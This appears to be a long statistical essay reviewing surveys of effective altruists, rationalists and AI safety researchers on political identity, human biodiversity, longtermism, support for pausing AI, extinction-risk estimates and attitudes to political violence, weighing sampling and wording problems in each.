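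Rethink Priorities saw no sign that left-wingers had been especially likely to leave, but its data support that theory slightly more than this suggests. The gap between 77% and 73% looks small, but with groups of this size it would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. Among the people Rethink Priorities could trace, departures alone would have cut the left's share by about four points, while people changing their political label cut it by about ten, so departures seem to be the smaller part of the explanation. Some of the missing people may also have skipped the survey or used a new email address without leaving the movement. People on the right were the most likely to disappear, with 67 of 79 doing so.

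### Alignment researchers

The most direct evidence on AI safety researchers comes from AE Studio's survey in the spring of 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 55% of roughly 125 alignment researchers considered themselves politically progressive to some extent. Only four called themselves conservative. The rest held varied views, and many wrote in their own label.

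Four people out of 125 is 3.2%, but even with a random sample of this size, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%. Other answers in the survey are consistent with a low share. The researchers scored very low on traditionalism, which measures how much a person values authority, loyalty and established customs. Their scores on liberty, which covers resistance to government control and support for private wealth, were spread around the middle with a slight lean towards liberty. This is some evidence against the idea that the field is full of committed libertarians.

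The incentive for taking the survey weakens the sample. AE Studio donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent, rather than paying respondents themselves. AI Safety Camp, a training programme that had publicly said it needed money, received 37 of the 93 donations, or $1,480 of the $3,720 total. One respondent later said that somebody had shared the survey in the camp's chat group and that the donation had been a strong reason to fill it in. The same respondent was unsure whether they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher.

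If many people took AE Studio's survey because of the camp, it describes newcomers better than it describes established researchers. One respondent noticed in the data that about 75% of those who had never published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 55% of those who had. AE Studio replied that only seven of the 124 participants had mentioned being involved with the camp, that about 80% had funding for their work and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. By its count, 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

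The incentive, a donation to a safety nonprofit, could also have affected the political results, because it appeals mainly to people who like such nonprofits. Engineers who work on safety at large companies and have little interest in the wider community had less reason to answer. They may be less progressive than the people who did answer, though they seem unlikely to be mostly conservative, given what other surveys show about AI researchers in general.

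### Readers of LessWrong

Scott Alexander ran the early LessWrong surveys, and a meetup organiser has run them since 2022. The number of participants rose from 1,090 in 2011 to 3,083 in 2016, then fell to 61 in 2020. It was 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. In the table, "other left" combines social democrats, socialists, greens and communists. Smaller groups such as anarchists are missing, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

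| Year | Answers | Liberal | Other left | Libertarian | Conservative | Reactionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 34.5% | 27.1% | 32.3% | 2.8% | Not offered |
| 2022 | 165 | 27.3% | 24.2% | 33.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 493 | 32.3% | 32.9% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 258 | 36.4% | 26.4% | 27.5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

Libertarians are far more common in this survey than in the survey of effective altruists, and they were the largest group in 2022, partly because of how the question was designed. In *2022 Survey Results*, the organiser calls it an "unforced error" to have let people who chose "other" write in their own answer. Some linked to long definitions of their views, and one wrote "Moderate". In 2023 the organiser moved write-in answers to a separate question, and liberals were the largest group.

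The same results contain a clerical error. One part of the page lists 36 Democrats and two Republicans, but a later part lists seven Republicans for the same number of Democrats. The two parts also give opposite answers on how many people vote (40 or 123). Democrats heavily outnumber Republicans on either count, but the ratio could be 18 to one or about five to one.

Respondents in 2022 also rated several policies from 1 to 5, which helps clarify what the labels mean. On average, they strongly favoured abortion rights (4.2) and open immigration (4.1), and mildly favoured a basic income (3.7) and feminism (3.4). Although 34% identified as libertarian, respondents on average leaned only slightly towards lower taxes (2.7) and a lower minimum wage (2.8). The typical respondent was therefore socially liberal and close to the centre on economics.

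It is also unclear how many respondents are part of the community. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) encouraged people who consider themselves only "rationalist adjacent" to take part, partly because they make a useful control group. Critics who quote the overall figures are therefore also describing some people outside the core community.

### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

Alexander's own surveys are much larger because every subscriber to his blog gets the invitation by email. Nearly 6,000 people took the 2025 survey. Among those who chose an American party, about 65% picked the Democrats and 10% the Republicans, compared with 28% and 26% in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because 44% of the American public called themselves independents and only 3% of Alexander's readers did. But Democrats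 outnumbered Republicans by more than six to one among the readers, compared with roughly one to one among the public.

Few ACX readers liked Donald Trump. In *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 7.4% rated him 4 or 5 on a five-point favourability scale, up from 4.3% the year before. Alexander attributes the rise to Trump's election victory. Readers were lenient about both shoplifting and homeless encampments. Most wanted the police to arrest people who harassed others, and in some cases to commit those who seemed mentally ill, but otherwise to leave the camp alone.

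The 2024 edition asked people whether they identified with LessWrong or effective altruism, so its results can be broken down by community. Nearly 70% of all respondents placed themselves on the left half of a ten-point scale. Those who identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest, and were more often liberal or libertarian and less often conservative, neoreactionary or alt-right. This is some evidence against the idea that the most committed rationalists are to the right of the blog's casual readers.

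Among the effective altruists, almost half were liberals, 30.5% social democrats, 15.3% libertarians and 4% conservatives. On the ten-point scale, 16.4% placed themselves on the right half, far more than the 4.5% in the movement's own survey, for two reasons. Effective altruists who read Alexander's blog are probably closer to the rationalists than other effective altruists are. The scale also has no midpoint, so centrists must choose a side. In the whole sample, 9.7% chose the point immediately to the right of centre, where many centrists presumably ended up, and only 2.9% were more than two steps to the right.

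### Compared with whom?

AI researchers in general are a useful comparison group because they are also technical and highly educated. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 of them in May 2024 about their political views and whether AI could become conscious. The team emailed randomly selected people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022, without revealing the topic, and paid each respondent $50. Random selection avoids the problem of recruiting through one community's website, though 94% of those who received the email didn't take part.

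On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), 69.5% of the AI researchers placed themselves left of the midpoint. Dreksler and colleagues asked the same question of 825 American adults, chosen to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and party, and 44.4% placed themselves left of the midpoint. *Political Viewpoint*, from the polling company YouGov, gives the results of a poll of 3,288 American citizens at the end of 2024, which used seven labels from "far left" to "far right".

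| Group | Scale | Left of centre | Furthest left | Furthest right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective altruists (Rethink Priorities) | Left to right in five steps, plus libertarian and other | 70% | No "far left" option | No "far right" option |
| AI researchers (Dreksler and colleagues) | 0 to 10 | 69.5% | 5% | 0.9% |
| American adults (Dreksler and colleagues) | 0 to 10 | 44.4% | 11.7% | 6.2% |
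| American adults (YouGov) | Seven labels, plus "not sure" | 26% | 6% | 7% |
| Kamala Harris's voters (YouGov) | Seven labels, plus "not sure" | 61% | 12% | 1% |

The two samples of American adults were both meant to represent the same country in the same year, but the left's share was 44.4% in one and 26% in the other. Part of the gap comes from YouGov's "not sure" option, which 15% chose. Leaving those people out raises the left's share to 31%, so about 14 points remain unexplained. Some people may find it easier to choose the number 4 than to call themselves "centre-left", and the people who sign up for one company's surveys may differ from those who sign up for another's. A ten-point difference between two of these surveys could therefore come from how they were conducted rather than from a difference in political views.

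Other mismatches make the comparison with effective altruists less exact. Their survey is international, and a centrist in Germany or Britain might be on the left in Texas. It also counts libertarians separately, whereas on a numerical scale they have to place themselves somewhere between left and right. Counting all of them as right-wing would raise the movement's right-leaning share from 4.5% to 11.8%, still well below the 34% of Americans who told YouGov they were right of centre.

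Converting two groups' answers to a common scale can hide the difference between them. One analyst compared Alexander's readers with the American public by replacing each reader's answer with its rank among the readers, then stretching the ranks over the public's seven-point scale. This method puts the median reader close to the moderate midpoint whatever the readers believe, so even a readership made up entirely of socialists would have come out as moderate. The analyst had taken the method from a language model and admitted that it was unsound.

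Despite these problems, the gap between effective altruists and the American public is too large for question wording to explain. Youth doesn't explain it either, since 28% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that they were left of centre. Among those in households earning at least $100,000, the figure was 31%. But effective altruists hardly differ from AI researchers. Their politics seem roughly what one would expect of highly educated people in technical work.

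AI researchers were further left than the public on average, but fewer of them were at either end of the scale. Only 5% chose 0, the far-left end, which is less than half the public's share, and 0.9% chose 10, the far-right end, which is about a seventh of the public's share. Rethink Priorities' survey of effective altruists has no "far left" answer, so we can't tell whether the same is true of them. Someone who answers "left" could be a mainstream Democrat or a revolutionary.

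### Eight effective altruists with far-right labels

Critics looking for far-right effective altruists can cite a few survey responses. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) had 5,981 respondents. Among self-identified effective altruists in the published data, three chose "alt-right" as their political affiliation and five chose "neoreactionary".

Before counting eight members of the far right, one has to allow for careless answers. Alexander popularised a rule of thumb for this in 2013, after a poll in which 4% of Americans said that lizard people control the world. He suggested treating 4% as the share of people who will say almost anything in a survey. If 4% of respondents choose at random among eight political labels, the share that lands on each label is

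4% ÷ 8 = 0.5%.

The five neoreactionaries made up less than 1% of the effective altruists in the sample, so the sample included more than 500 effective altruists. If it included 600, accidental answers would average three for each label, or six for the two labels together. If it included 800, they would average eight for the two labels, which is the number observed. Even with 600, chance would produce eight or more about a quarter of the time. The responses are therefore compatible with the sample containing no sincere member of the far right.

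Several of the eight answers could also be sincere, because the 4% rate of random answers may be too high for this audience. People who volunteer for a long survey by a blogger they like are probably more careful than people answering a telephone poll. If only 1% answered at random, the two labels would have received between one and two accidental answers among 600 people, and most of the eight would be sincere.

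In 2022, the organiser of the LessWrong survey tried to gauge how many answers were jokes by asking for the probability that shape-shifting reptiles control the world. The average was 0.3%, and the highest answer among respondents the organiser had flagged as suspicious was 7%. The organiser had expected saboteurs, but those who gave the reptiles at least a 1% chance mostly answered the other questions like everybody else. Some of them may have been reluctant to call anything impossible. These results suggest that pranksters were rare, although the survey had only 186 respondents. A few joke answers could still distort the results for very small categories. All three respondents who belonged to a Christian church that was neither Catholic nor Protestant were among those flagged.

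YouGov's poll also suggests that some people choose extreme labels by mistake. About 1% of those who described their ideology as "very conservative" also said they were on the far left, and 1% of Harris's voters said they were on the far right. A few of these people may have held unusual combinations of views, but most had probably clicked the wrong box or misunderstood a term. If the eight effective altruists were all sincere, and there were only 500 in the sample, they would make up 1.6% of it. That upper estimate for this sample is not much higher than the share of Harris's voters who put themselves on the far right.

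Researchers have found the same problem in surveys about much more dangerous behaviour. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a survey suggested that about 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves. Litman and colleagues repeated the question in *Did People Really Drink Bleach to Prevent COVID-19?* (2020), along with some impossible ones, such as whether the person had recently suffered a fatal heart attack. Careless or mischievous respondents accounted for 80 to 90% of the reports of swallowing household cleaners. Checking whether the eight effective altruists' other answers made sense could similarly help show whether they were sincere.

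### Have rationalists moved to the right?

Some people inside the community believe its politics have changed. In *jenn's shortform*, a LessWrong user called jenn tried to explain why rationalists had "trended a bit more right wing over time". Many early members came from atheist forums, and jenn thinks they were unusually irritated when the dominant culture endorsed a bad argument. Around 2010, the bad arguments they met online were often religious, such as the case for intelligent design. Later they were more often crude versions of social justice, such as the claim that IQ is a white supremacist idea. On this account, newcomers would have looked left-wing at first and right-wing later, even if the community kept attracting the same sort of person.

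Other users doubted that views had shifted. One found that the share of liberals in several years of LessWrong surveys had stayed about the same, and guessed that, because of Trump, fewer American rationalists voted Republican than before. jenn then clarified that rationalists were still very progressive and that the shift was small. jenn's evidence was mostly about what people discussed. Members, jenn said, linked more often to Hanania and Cremieux, seemed more sympathetic to free markets, and had begun to reopen arguments about abortion and the acceptance of gay people through their interest in raising birth rates.

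The reply was that none of this was new to the community. LessWrong's users had discussed Curtis Yarvin and race and IQ in the site's early years, and the typical member had already been sympathetic to libertarianism ten years earlier. The surveys support the point about libertarians, who made up 32.3% of respondents in 2011 and 27.5% in 2024. They also show no decline in the left, with liberals and the other left-wing groups in the table making up about 62% of respondents in 2011 and 63% in 2024.

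The survey had 16 conservatives and reactionaries in both 2023 and 2024. Their share rose from 3.2% to 6.2% because the number of other respondents fell by about half. A difference of this size between two samples this small isn't strong evidence of a change, and it might only mean that right-leaning readers were more likely to keep taking the survey.

The recent LessWrong surveys are too small to settle the dispute. jenn suggested that the right-wing share might have risen from 15% to 20% in ten years. Each survey would need about 900 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change at the usual standard of statistical significance, but the 2024 survey had only 279. Another user objected that a five-point change in a decade was so ordinary that it hardly needed a theory, which is a fair objection to the theory but doesn't show that no change took place.

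Alexander's surveys are large enough to detect a small change, and they show one. Trump's favourability rose from 4.3% to 7.4% among nearly 6,000 people, a difference of about 185 people, which is far too large to be chance. The rise may reflect his election win more than his admirers' principles, since many people warm to a winner, and more than nine in ten readers still did not view him favourably. Together with the drift towards the centre among effective altruists, the rise makes a modest recent shift plausible, but the surveys do not support the idea that the community has become right-wing.

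The topics people write about can change much more than their votes. One user in the discussion had noticed posts making the effective altruist case for Trump but none for Harris. Another replied that a post for Harris would have been odd in a community where most people already voted for Democrats. A post for the majority's candidate has few readers left to persuade, so dissenters write the memorable posts. A visitor who judged the community by its posts could easily conclude that it was divided between the parties or even favoured Trump.

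A related explanation is that rationalists have become more hostile to the left without joining the right. Many live in coastal cities and work in places where almost everyone is on the left, so they argue with left-wing colleagues and have too little contact with conservatives to be annoyed by them. One participant thought this had made some members complacent, pointing to admirers of Hanania who voted for Trump in 2024 and were then surprised by his hostility to free trade. If the explanation is right, how much members criticize the left is a poor guide to how they vote.

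Political labels can also change while a person's views stay the same. One user gave the example of the journalist Glenn Greenwald, whom people once called left-wing and now often call right-wing, although he has kept the same opinions on the issues that matter most to him. The label for distrust of official experts has changed in a similar way, so a rationalist who distrusted authorities in 2008 and still does may appear to have moved to the right.

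### People who avoid the label

The most serious objection to all of these figures is that people with extreme views may not describe themselves that way. "Alt-right" is mostly a term of abuse, and few people apply it to themselves. Hanania, who has disowned his early far-right writing, would presumably not choose it. A survey of people who agree with him could therefore find nobody who identifies as "alt-right", even if a critic would consider them far right.

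Some respondents may also be afraid to answer honestly. Alexander removes certain political questions from the data he publishes because people "might get in trouble for answering honestly". About 480 of the 5,981 people who took his 2024 survey did not agree to make their responses public, and anyone with a view that could get them fired had a good reason to be among them. Plenty of people refuse for general privacy reasons, so there is no reason to think the missing people are all neoreactionaries, which would make the breakdown of effective altruists badly wrong. But the published counts of people with such views are probably a little low.

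Even ordinary labels mean different things to different people. Only 41% of Americans told YouGov that "liberal" always means someone on the left, and 6% said it never does. Among people who called themselves liberal, 11% also said they were right of centre. The word is likely to be at least as ambiguous on LessWrong, where "classical liberal" is a popular write-in answer. Alexander reworded the "neoreactionary" option in 2022, noting that the word doesn't really mean "like Singapore". Such a change can alter how many people choose the option even if nobody's views change.

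A single left-right scale also hides unusual combinations of views. One participant in an EA Forum discussion described rationalists as centre-left on most subjects but very right-wing on eugenics and on biological differences between races and sexes. Another participant thought rationalists were well to the left of the average citizen but to the right of most journalists and academics, which would help explain why both groups so often see them as right-wing.

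Defenders can reasonably reply that labels aren't the only evidence. The LessWrong survey asked about policies on abortion and immigration, and the answers were strongly liberal, so the respondents were not generally conservatives using another label. But those answers are little evidence of their views on race. Members of Rethink Priorities' audience have asked it to measure political views on more than one dimension, and its researchers agree that this would be useful. Asking about particular beliefs would also let people answer without accepting anyone's label for those who hold them.

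## What surveys show about particular extreme beliefs

A survey can find far more supporters of a belief by asking about it directly than by asking people to choose a political label. In Scott Alexander's 2024 survey, eight effective altruists called themselves alt-right or neoreactionary. In 2020, he had asked his readers about human biodiversity, and 232 effective altruists gave a favourable answer. Different people took the two surveys, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Most of the 232 presumably thought of themselves as liberals, social democrats or libertarians.

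LessWrong's survey gained its own question on human biodiversity after a user complained about its reliance on labels like "liberal" and "conservative".

### Human biodiversity

In 2020, Alexander asked readers to rate their opinion of human biodiversity (HBD) from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable), giving as an example "the belief that races differ genetically in socially relevant ways". In 2023, after Nick Bostrom's old email became public, the forecaster Nuño Sempere picked out the answers of readers who had identified as effective altruists and published them on his blog, Measure is unceasing, in *Prevalence of belief in “human biodiversity” amongst self-reported EA respondents*.

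| Answer | Effective altruists | Share of those who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (very unfavourable) | 174 | 18.9% |
| 2 | 227 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 288 | 31.3% |
| 4 | 175 | 19.0% |
| 5 (very favourable) | 57 | 6.2% |

Another 22 people left the question blank, so 921 answered it. The totals on each side are

- favourable: (175 + 57) ÷ 921 = 232 ÷ 921 ≈ 25%
- unfavourable: (174 + 227) ÷ 921 = 401 ÷ 921 ≈ 44%

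Careless answers can't account for this. If 4% of the 921 respondents had picked a number at random, about seven of them would have chosen each answer. That would still leave about 50 people who sincerely answered 5 and more than 200 whose sincere answers were on the favourable side.

Among all the blog's readers, 29.5% were favourable (20.8% chose 4 and 8.7% chose 5). Effective altruists made up 13.6% of the sample, so the figure for everyone else was about 30%. With this many respondents, a five-point gap would arise by chance less than once in 500 times. Effective altruists were a little less sympathetic to HBD than the blog's other readers, so identifying with the movement doesn't seem to have made readers favourable.

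Sempere thought the wording exaggerated support. "Biodiversity" has pleasant associations, and he expected fewer people to approve if the question had asked about some races being "genetically stupider". "Socially relevant" is vague and could cover inherited diseases or skin colour, which is genetic and has mattered a great deal socially, as well as intelligence. *Genetic determinism, technology optimism, and race* notes that genomics is increasingly intertwined with how Americans understand race, so some respondents may have had medicine or ancestry tests in mind. But readers of this blog had seen many arguments about race and IQ, and most probably knew what the phrase usually means.

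A similar question on LessWrong confused one user, who didn't see what it would mean for HBD to be false. Another user replied that the question, like one about feminism, measured sympathy for a movement and its cluster of ideas rather than belief that something was true. On that reading, someone who answered 4 could believe in genetic differences in intelligence or could merely think the subject deserves a hearing.

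Sempere also tried turning the answers into a probability, while warning that the result "isn't really all that meaningful". He gave each answer a credence, meaning how likely he thought a person choosing it would consider HBD to be true. The credences rose from 3% for an answer of 1 through 20%, 50% and 80% to 95% for a 5, and he counted blanks as 50%. Multiplying each credence by the number of people, then dividing the total by 993, gives

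(5.2 + 45.4 + 144 + 140 + 54.2 + 11) ÷ 993 ≈ 40%.

The six groups add up to 943 people, not 993, which may be a one-digit typing error. He also wrote that an answer of 1 should count as 5%, but used 3%. Correcting both gives 43%. The probabilities assigned to the five answers matter much more than either error. Setting them at 1%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 95% would give 31% from the same responses. Quoting the 40% as something effective altruists believe would be misleading, because they were never asked for a probability.

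### How far the 25% extends

*Measure is unceasing* points out that the readers of one blog aren't a fair sample of effective altruists. Alexander has written sympathetically about some hereditarian claims, which may have attracted readers who agreed with him and put off others. Sempere also counted only people who answered "yes" when asked if they were effective altruists, and left out the third of all readers who answered "sorta".

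Still, the raw number sets a rough minimum. If the movement had 7,400 active members at the time, 232 people would be about 3% of them, assuming all 232 were active and sincere. The share would reach 25% only if members who didn't read the blog were just as favourable as those who did, which seems unlikely. The true share is probably between those figures, but the data don't show where.

Even 3% may be more than some members would expect from their own experience. One EA Forum user, a Black community organiser who had met only "respect and love" in the movement, saw the figures for all readers and guessed that 1 to 5% of effective altruists believed in HBD. The true figure could be higher and still fit the organiser's experience, because most people who hold such a view don't bring it up with a Black colleague.

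The figure shows very little about AI safety researchers. The field had about 400 full-time staff in 2022, so even if all of them had read the blog, taken the survey and identified as effective altruists, most of the 921 would have been other people. Nobody has published a breakdown by occupation. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their morals and politics, but its published findings include nothing on race.

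The blog's readers are difficult to compare with the general public because nobody seems to have asked a representative sample the same question. In the General Social Survey, roughly a tenth or fewer of Americans in recent decades have agreed that Black people have worse jobs, income and housing because they have less inborn ability to learn. That is well below 25%, but the survey's question is much blunter, and answering yes means accepting genes as an explanation for poverty. Someone could rate HBD a 4 on Alexander's scale and still answer no. The comparison gives some reason to suspect that the blog's readers were more hereditarian than other Americans, but it can't show by how much.

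No expert survey offers a fair comparison either. Many biological anthropologists and human geneticists, perhaps an overwhelming majority, hold that race is not a genetic concept, because racial categories poorly represent the pattern of human variation. They would presumably rate HBD low if asked. Nobody appears to have asked graduates of the same age in technical jobs to rate it.

Alexander asked about HBD in several years. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* gives an average rating of 2.7 among all readers, slightly below the midpoint of 3. They rated feminism higher (3.3) and Donald Trump much lower (1.7). The effective altruists in the 2020 survey also averaged 2.7. Alexander asked about HBD again in 2022, in a survey with 7,341 responses (Astral Codex Ten, *2022 ACX Survey Results*). In 2024 and 2025 he withheld some sensitive political answers from the public data, so answers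 about HBD might be missing even if he asked for them. He offers fuller data to people who email him with a good reason. Without that data, the only breakdown for effective altruists is from 2020, before the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's company and the dispute over Bostrom's email, either of which could have changed who belongs to the movement.

### Longtermism

Effective altruists disagree about longtermism more than their critics suggest or they themselves predict. In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked about 3,000 of them whether doing good depends above all on how we affect the very long-term future, and 46% agreed while 37% disagreed (Elsey and Moss 2024, *EA Survey*). In 2024, the average answer was neutral, slightly less favorable than in 2022 (Pedersen and Moss, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*). In both years, the answers had two peaks, one among people who mostly agreed and one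 among people who mostly disagreed.

Respondents were similarly divided about money. On average, in 2024 they wanted 35% of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, 37% to people alive now or soon and 24% to animals. Those who considered themselves highly engaged wanted 39% to go to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Critics are therefore right that the movement's core is more longtermist than its edges, although even the highly engaged would spend most of the money on other causes.

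AE Studio surveyed effective altruists in 2024 and reached a different conclusion, calling their views on longtermism "lukewarm". A quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while 45% disagreed. About 30% welcomed the movement's shift towards such causes, and 35% did not. Respondents had expected others to be much keener on longtermism.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that the word "lukewarm" hid a split between supporters and opponents. He also thought AE Studio's questions might not measure support for longtermism, because someone could put AI risk first without wanting the movement to have a "primary focus", or could approve of the causes but think leaders had handled the shift badly. AE Studio answered that its respondents were more involved than Moss's, since they all spent more than five hours a week on a cause. Moss then looked only at people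 who worked for effective altruist organisations (more than 500) or did direct work on a cause (more than 800), and found that both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

Moss has the stronger case on priorities. His samples were several times larger, and AE Studio agreed that his results were a better guide for action. AE Studio had also sent technical alignment researchers to a separate survey, which removed many of the people most likely to favour work on AI. But the answers about longtermism in AE Studio's survey clustered around the middle, with no sign of two camps, and different questions may produce a different pattern. In both surveys, a large part of the movement was unconvinced by longtermism.

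Many people also support AI safety without accepting longtermism, though the two views tend to go together. In the 2024 survey, about 70% of respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, far more than accept any strong statement of longtermism. One reader asked why AI would be classed as a longtermist cause when many people in the movement expect the danger within ten years. Moss replied that those who rate AI highly also give almost twice as much to the longtermist category as others do.

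The argument that longtermism could justify an atrocity also requires other premises, including a willingness to act on expected value even when success is very unlikely. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions", but only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral if that made them more likely to have no impact at all, and 41% rejected it. If the 46% who agreed with longtermism were no more likely than other respondents to endorse risk neutrality, 17% of respondents would have held both views (0.46 × 0.37). The two views are positively correlated, so the actual share is probably higher, though it can't exceed 37%.

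Even those people may accept firm rules against killing, as William MacAskill does. Rethink Priorities didn't ask whether it would ever be right to harm people now for the sake of the future. That question would be simple to add, and critics would learn more from the answers than from another round of questions about longtermism in general.

### Pausing AI

Polls suggest that most Americans share some version of the wish to stop AI development, which is probably the belief in the field that outsiders find strangest. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of American adults favoured a pause in the summer of 2025 and 16% opposed one. In a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported in September 2026, 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban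 superintelligence.

There is much less evidence about effective altruists. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a 21-point scale from subsidising superintelligence to never building AGI, and got 39 votes. Five people wanted AGI never to be built, and ten wanted an immediate pause. About eight others would pause after a trigger such as mass unemployment or a Chernobyl-scale disaster. About 5% wanted to speed AI up.

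| Group | What they were asked about | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American adults, 2025 (Verasight) | Temporary pause until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| Likely American voters, 2026 (Data for Progress) | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | 68% |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 (AE Studio) | Pausing or dramatically slowing AI | About two-thirds |
| EA Forum users, 2025 (Denkenberger) | Pausing now, or never building AGI | 38% |

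The low figure in the last row doesn't mean that effective altruists are keener on AI than the public. It comes from only 39 votes, cast by people who chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. The voters could also choose from many other restrictions, while the public could only support a pause, oppose it or say they weren't sure. One voter disliked going beyond a ban on training systems above a certain size because anything stricter started to feel authoritarian.

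AE Studio's question to alignment researchers has a different flaw. A reader pointed out that it combined slowing AI down with pausing it, so someone who wanted a slowdown but opposed a pause would have had to say yes. AE Studio accepted that the question couldn't separate the two, and explained that it had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. So at most two-thirds of those researchers supported a full pause.

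The public's support may also be shallow. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, which probably raised support for it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters in a June 2026 poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI safety researchers differ from these voters mainly because they have rearranged their careers around the belief.

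### How the field's leaders see the risk

In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, the Centre for Effective Altruism's small gathering of leaders in the field. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. About a quarter put it at 50% or more. A similar share of voters in the June poll thought extinction likely, even though the leaders' question also covered a loss of power without extinction.

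These leaders are a narrow group. One critic complained on the EA Forum that the organisers had chosen people partly because they shared a cluster of views, which he thought covered perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety. Another objected that supporters of a pause, academic machine learning researchers and the staff of Yudkowsky's institute each have their own thinkers. The organisers agreed that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk. AI researchers who think the danger is small would have had little reason to attend.

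The survey does contain useful evidence about the accusation that AI safety researchers secretly support neoreaction, which calls for rule by an all-powerful chief executive. When asked which risks deserved more effort, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent authoritarian state. This was the most popular answer, and a group that secretly hoped for such a ruler would be unlikely to put it first. However, the organisers had given attendees several memos about this danger, which may have raised its score.

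### Handing over to AI

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers, effective altruists or rationalists whether humans should hand authority to AI systems. There is therefore no survey data to support Dean Ball's remark that many people in the field expect a handover and that some welcome it.

Comments from the February survey show that both attitudes exist among the leaders. One respondent didn't count it as disempowerment if people deliberately empowered "a successor species that retains many of our values". Another thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third expected that giving up control would probably end badly whatever alignment methods engineers used. The organisers published only a selection of comments, so we can't use them to tell how common each attitude is. The risk estimates are also hard to compare, because the first respondent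 left out a voluntary handover and others may have included it. Two people with the same fears could therefore have given quite different numbers.

The survey question that comes closest to measuring successionism is about digital minds. In 2022, Rethink Priorities asked whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 27% of effective altruists agreed while 43% disagreed. Agreement rose very slightly by 2024, but respondents on average remained mildly sceptical, and one of the two most common answers was "strongly disagree". Dan Hendrycks's charge that some utilitarians would risk humanity for a universe of happy AIs starts from this premise. But a person can accept the premise and still want humans and digital minds to flourish together. The 27% therefore hold one of the ideas behind successionism, but do not necessarily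 want humans replaced.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, asked related questions in two rounds of polls in 2026. The first round, reported in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), asked whether researchers undervalue giving AI specific values compared with keeping it under control. "Specific values" meant any goal other than deferring to humans. One respondent called control "a waste of time", while another preferred it as a temporary measure that could gain a few years. Someone who wants AI to have good values of its own may be more comfortable with handing control to AI, but may equally want those values as insurance in case human control fails.

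For the second round, CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, including Scott Alexander, and then 15 to anyone on the EA Forum. The panel leaned towards the view that an extra dollar would do more good spent on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) than on extinction and similar catastrophes. The wider community leaned the other way by the same amount, 1.2 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The panel's answer could look alarming, since a person who cares only about reducing suffering might see extinction as a solution.

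The panel's answer is weak evidence about the field. A reader noticed that close to half of the panel's members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards s-risks. In the comments on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), one user asked what percentage of effective altruists working on alignment were negative utilitarians, who hold that reducing suffering is all that matters. The user worried that people with such values were close to wanting to eradicate all life. One of the organisers explained that the poll implied no such view, but gave no percentage, and nobody else seems to have one.

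The same discussion shows how easily a survey answer could be mistaken for an extreme belief. The user was reacting to the statement that if animals still exist after AGI, "animal suffering will not persist". The user took this to mean that suffering would fall to zero, which seemed to require the end of animal life, but the organisers meant an end to factory farming and help for wild animals. A critic could have quoted agreement with the statement as evidence of a wish for extinction. Another respondent declined to vote because his answers could have ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions.

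### Political violence

There appear to be no survey data on support for political violence among effective altruists, rationalists or AI safety researchers. The closest evidence is a second poll by Denkenberger, in which roughly 70% of 27 voters thought it acceptable to work for an AI company in some role, and about half of that group accepted work on making AI more capable. People who find such jobs acceptable probably don't regard the companies' staff as enemies, but 27 votes on a forum can't rule out that a few people do.

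A proper survey would have to separate private attacks from force by governments. Yudkowsky supports air strikes to enforce a ban on dangerous AI but condemns individual violence. If the only question were whether force could be justified to stop AI, a truthful "yes" would group him with someone who attacks with a Molotov cocktail. The survey would also need checks for careless answers, because sincere supporters of private attacks are likely to be so rare that careless answers could outnumber theirs.

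Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. Suppose that all 2,078 people in the 2024 survey of effective altruists had answered such a question honestly, that they were a random sample of the movement, and that none of them supported attacks. When nobody in a sample of *n* people has some trait, the true share could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Here that is

3 ÷ 2,078 ≈ 0.14%,

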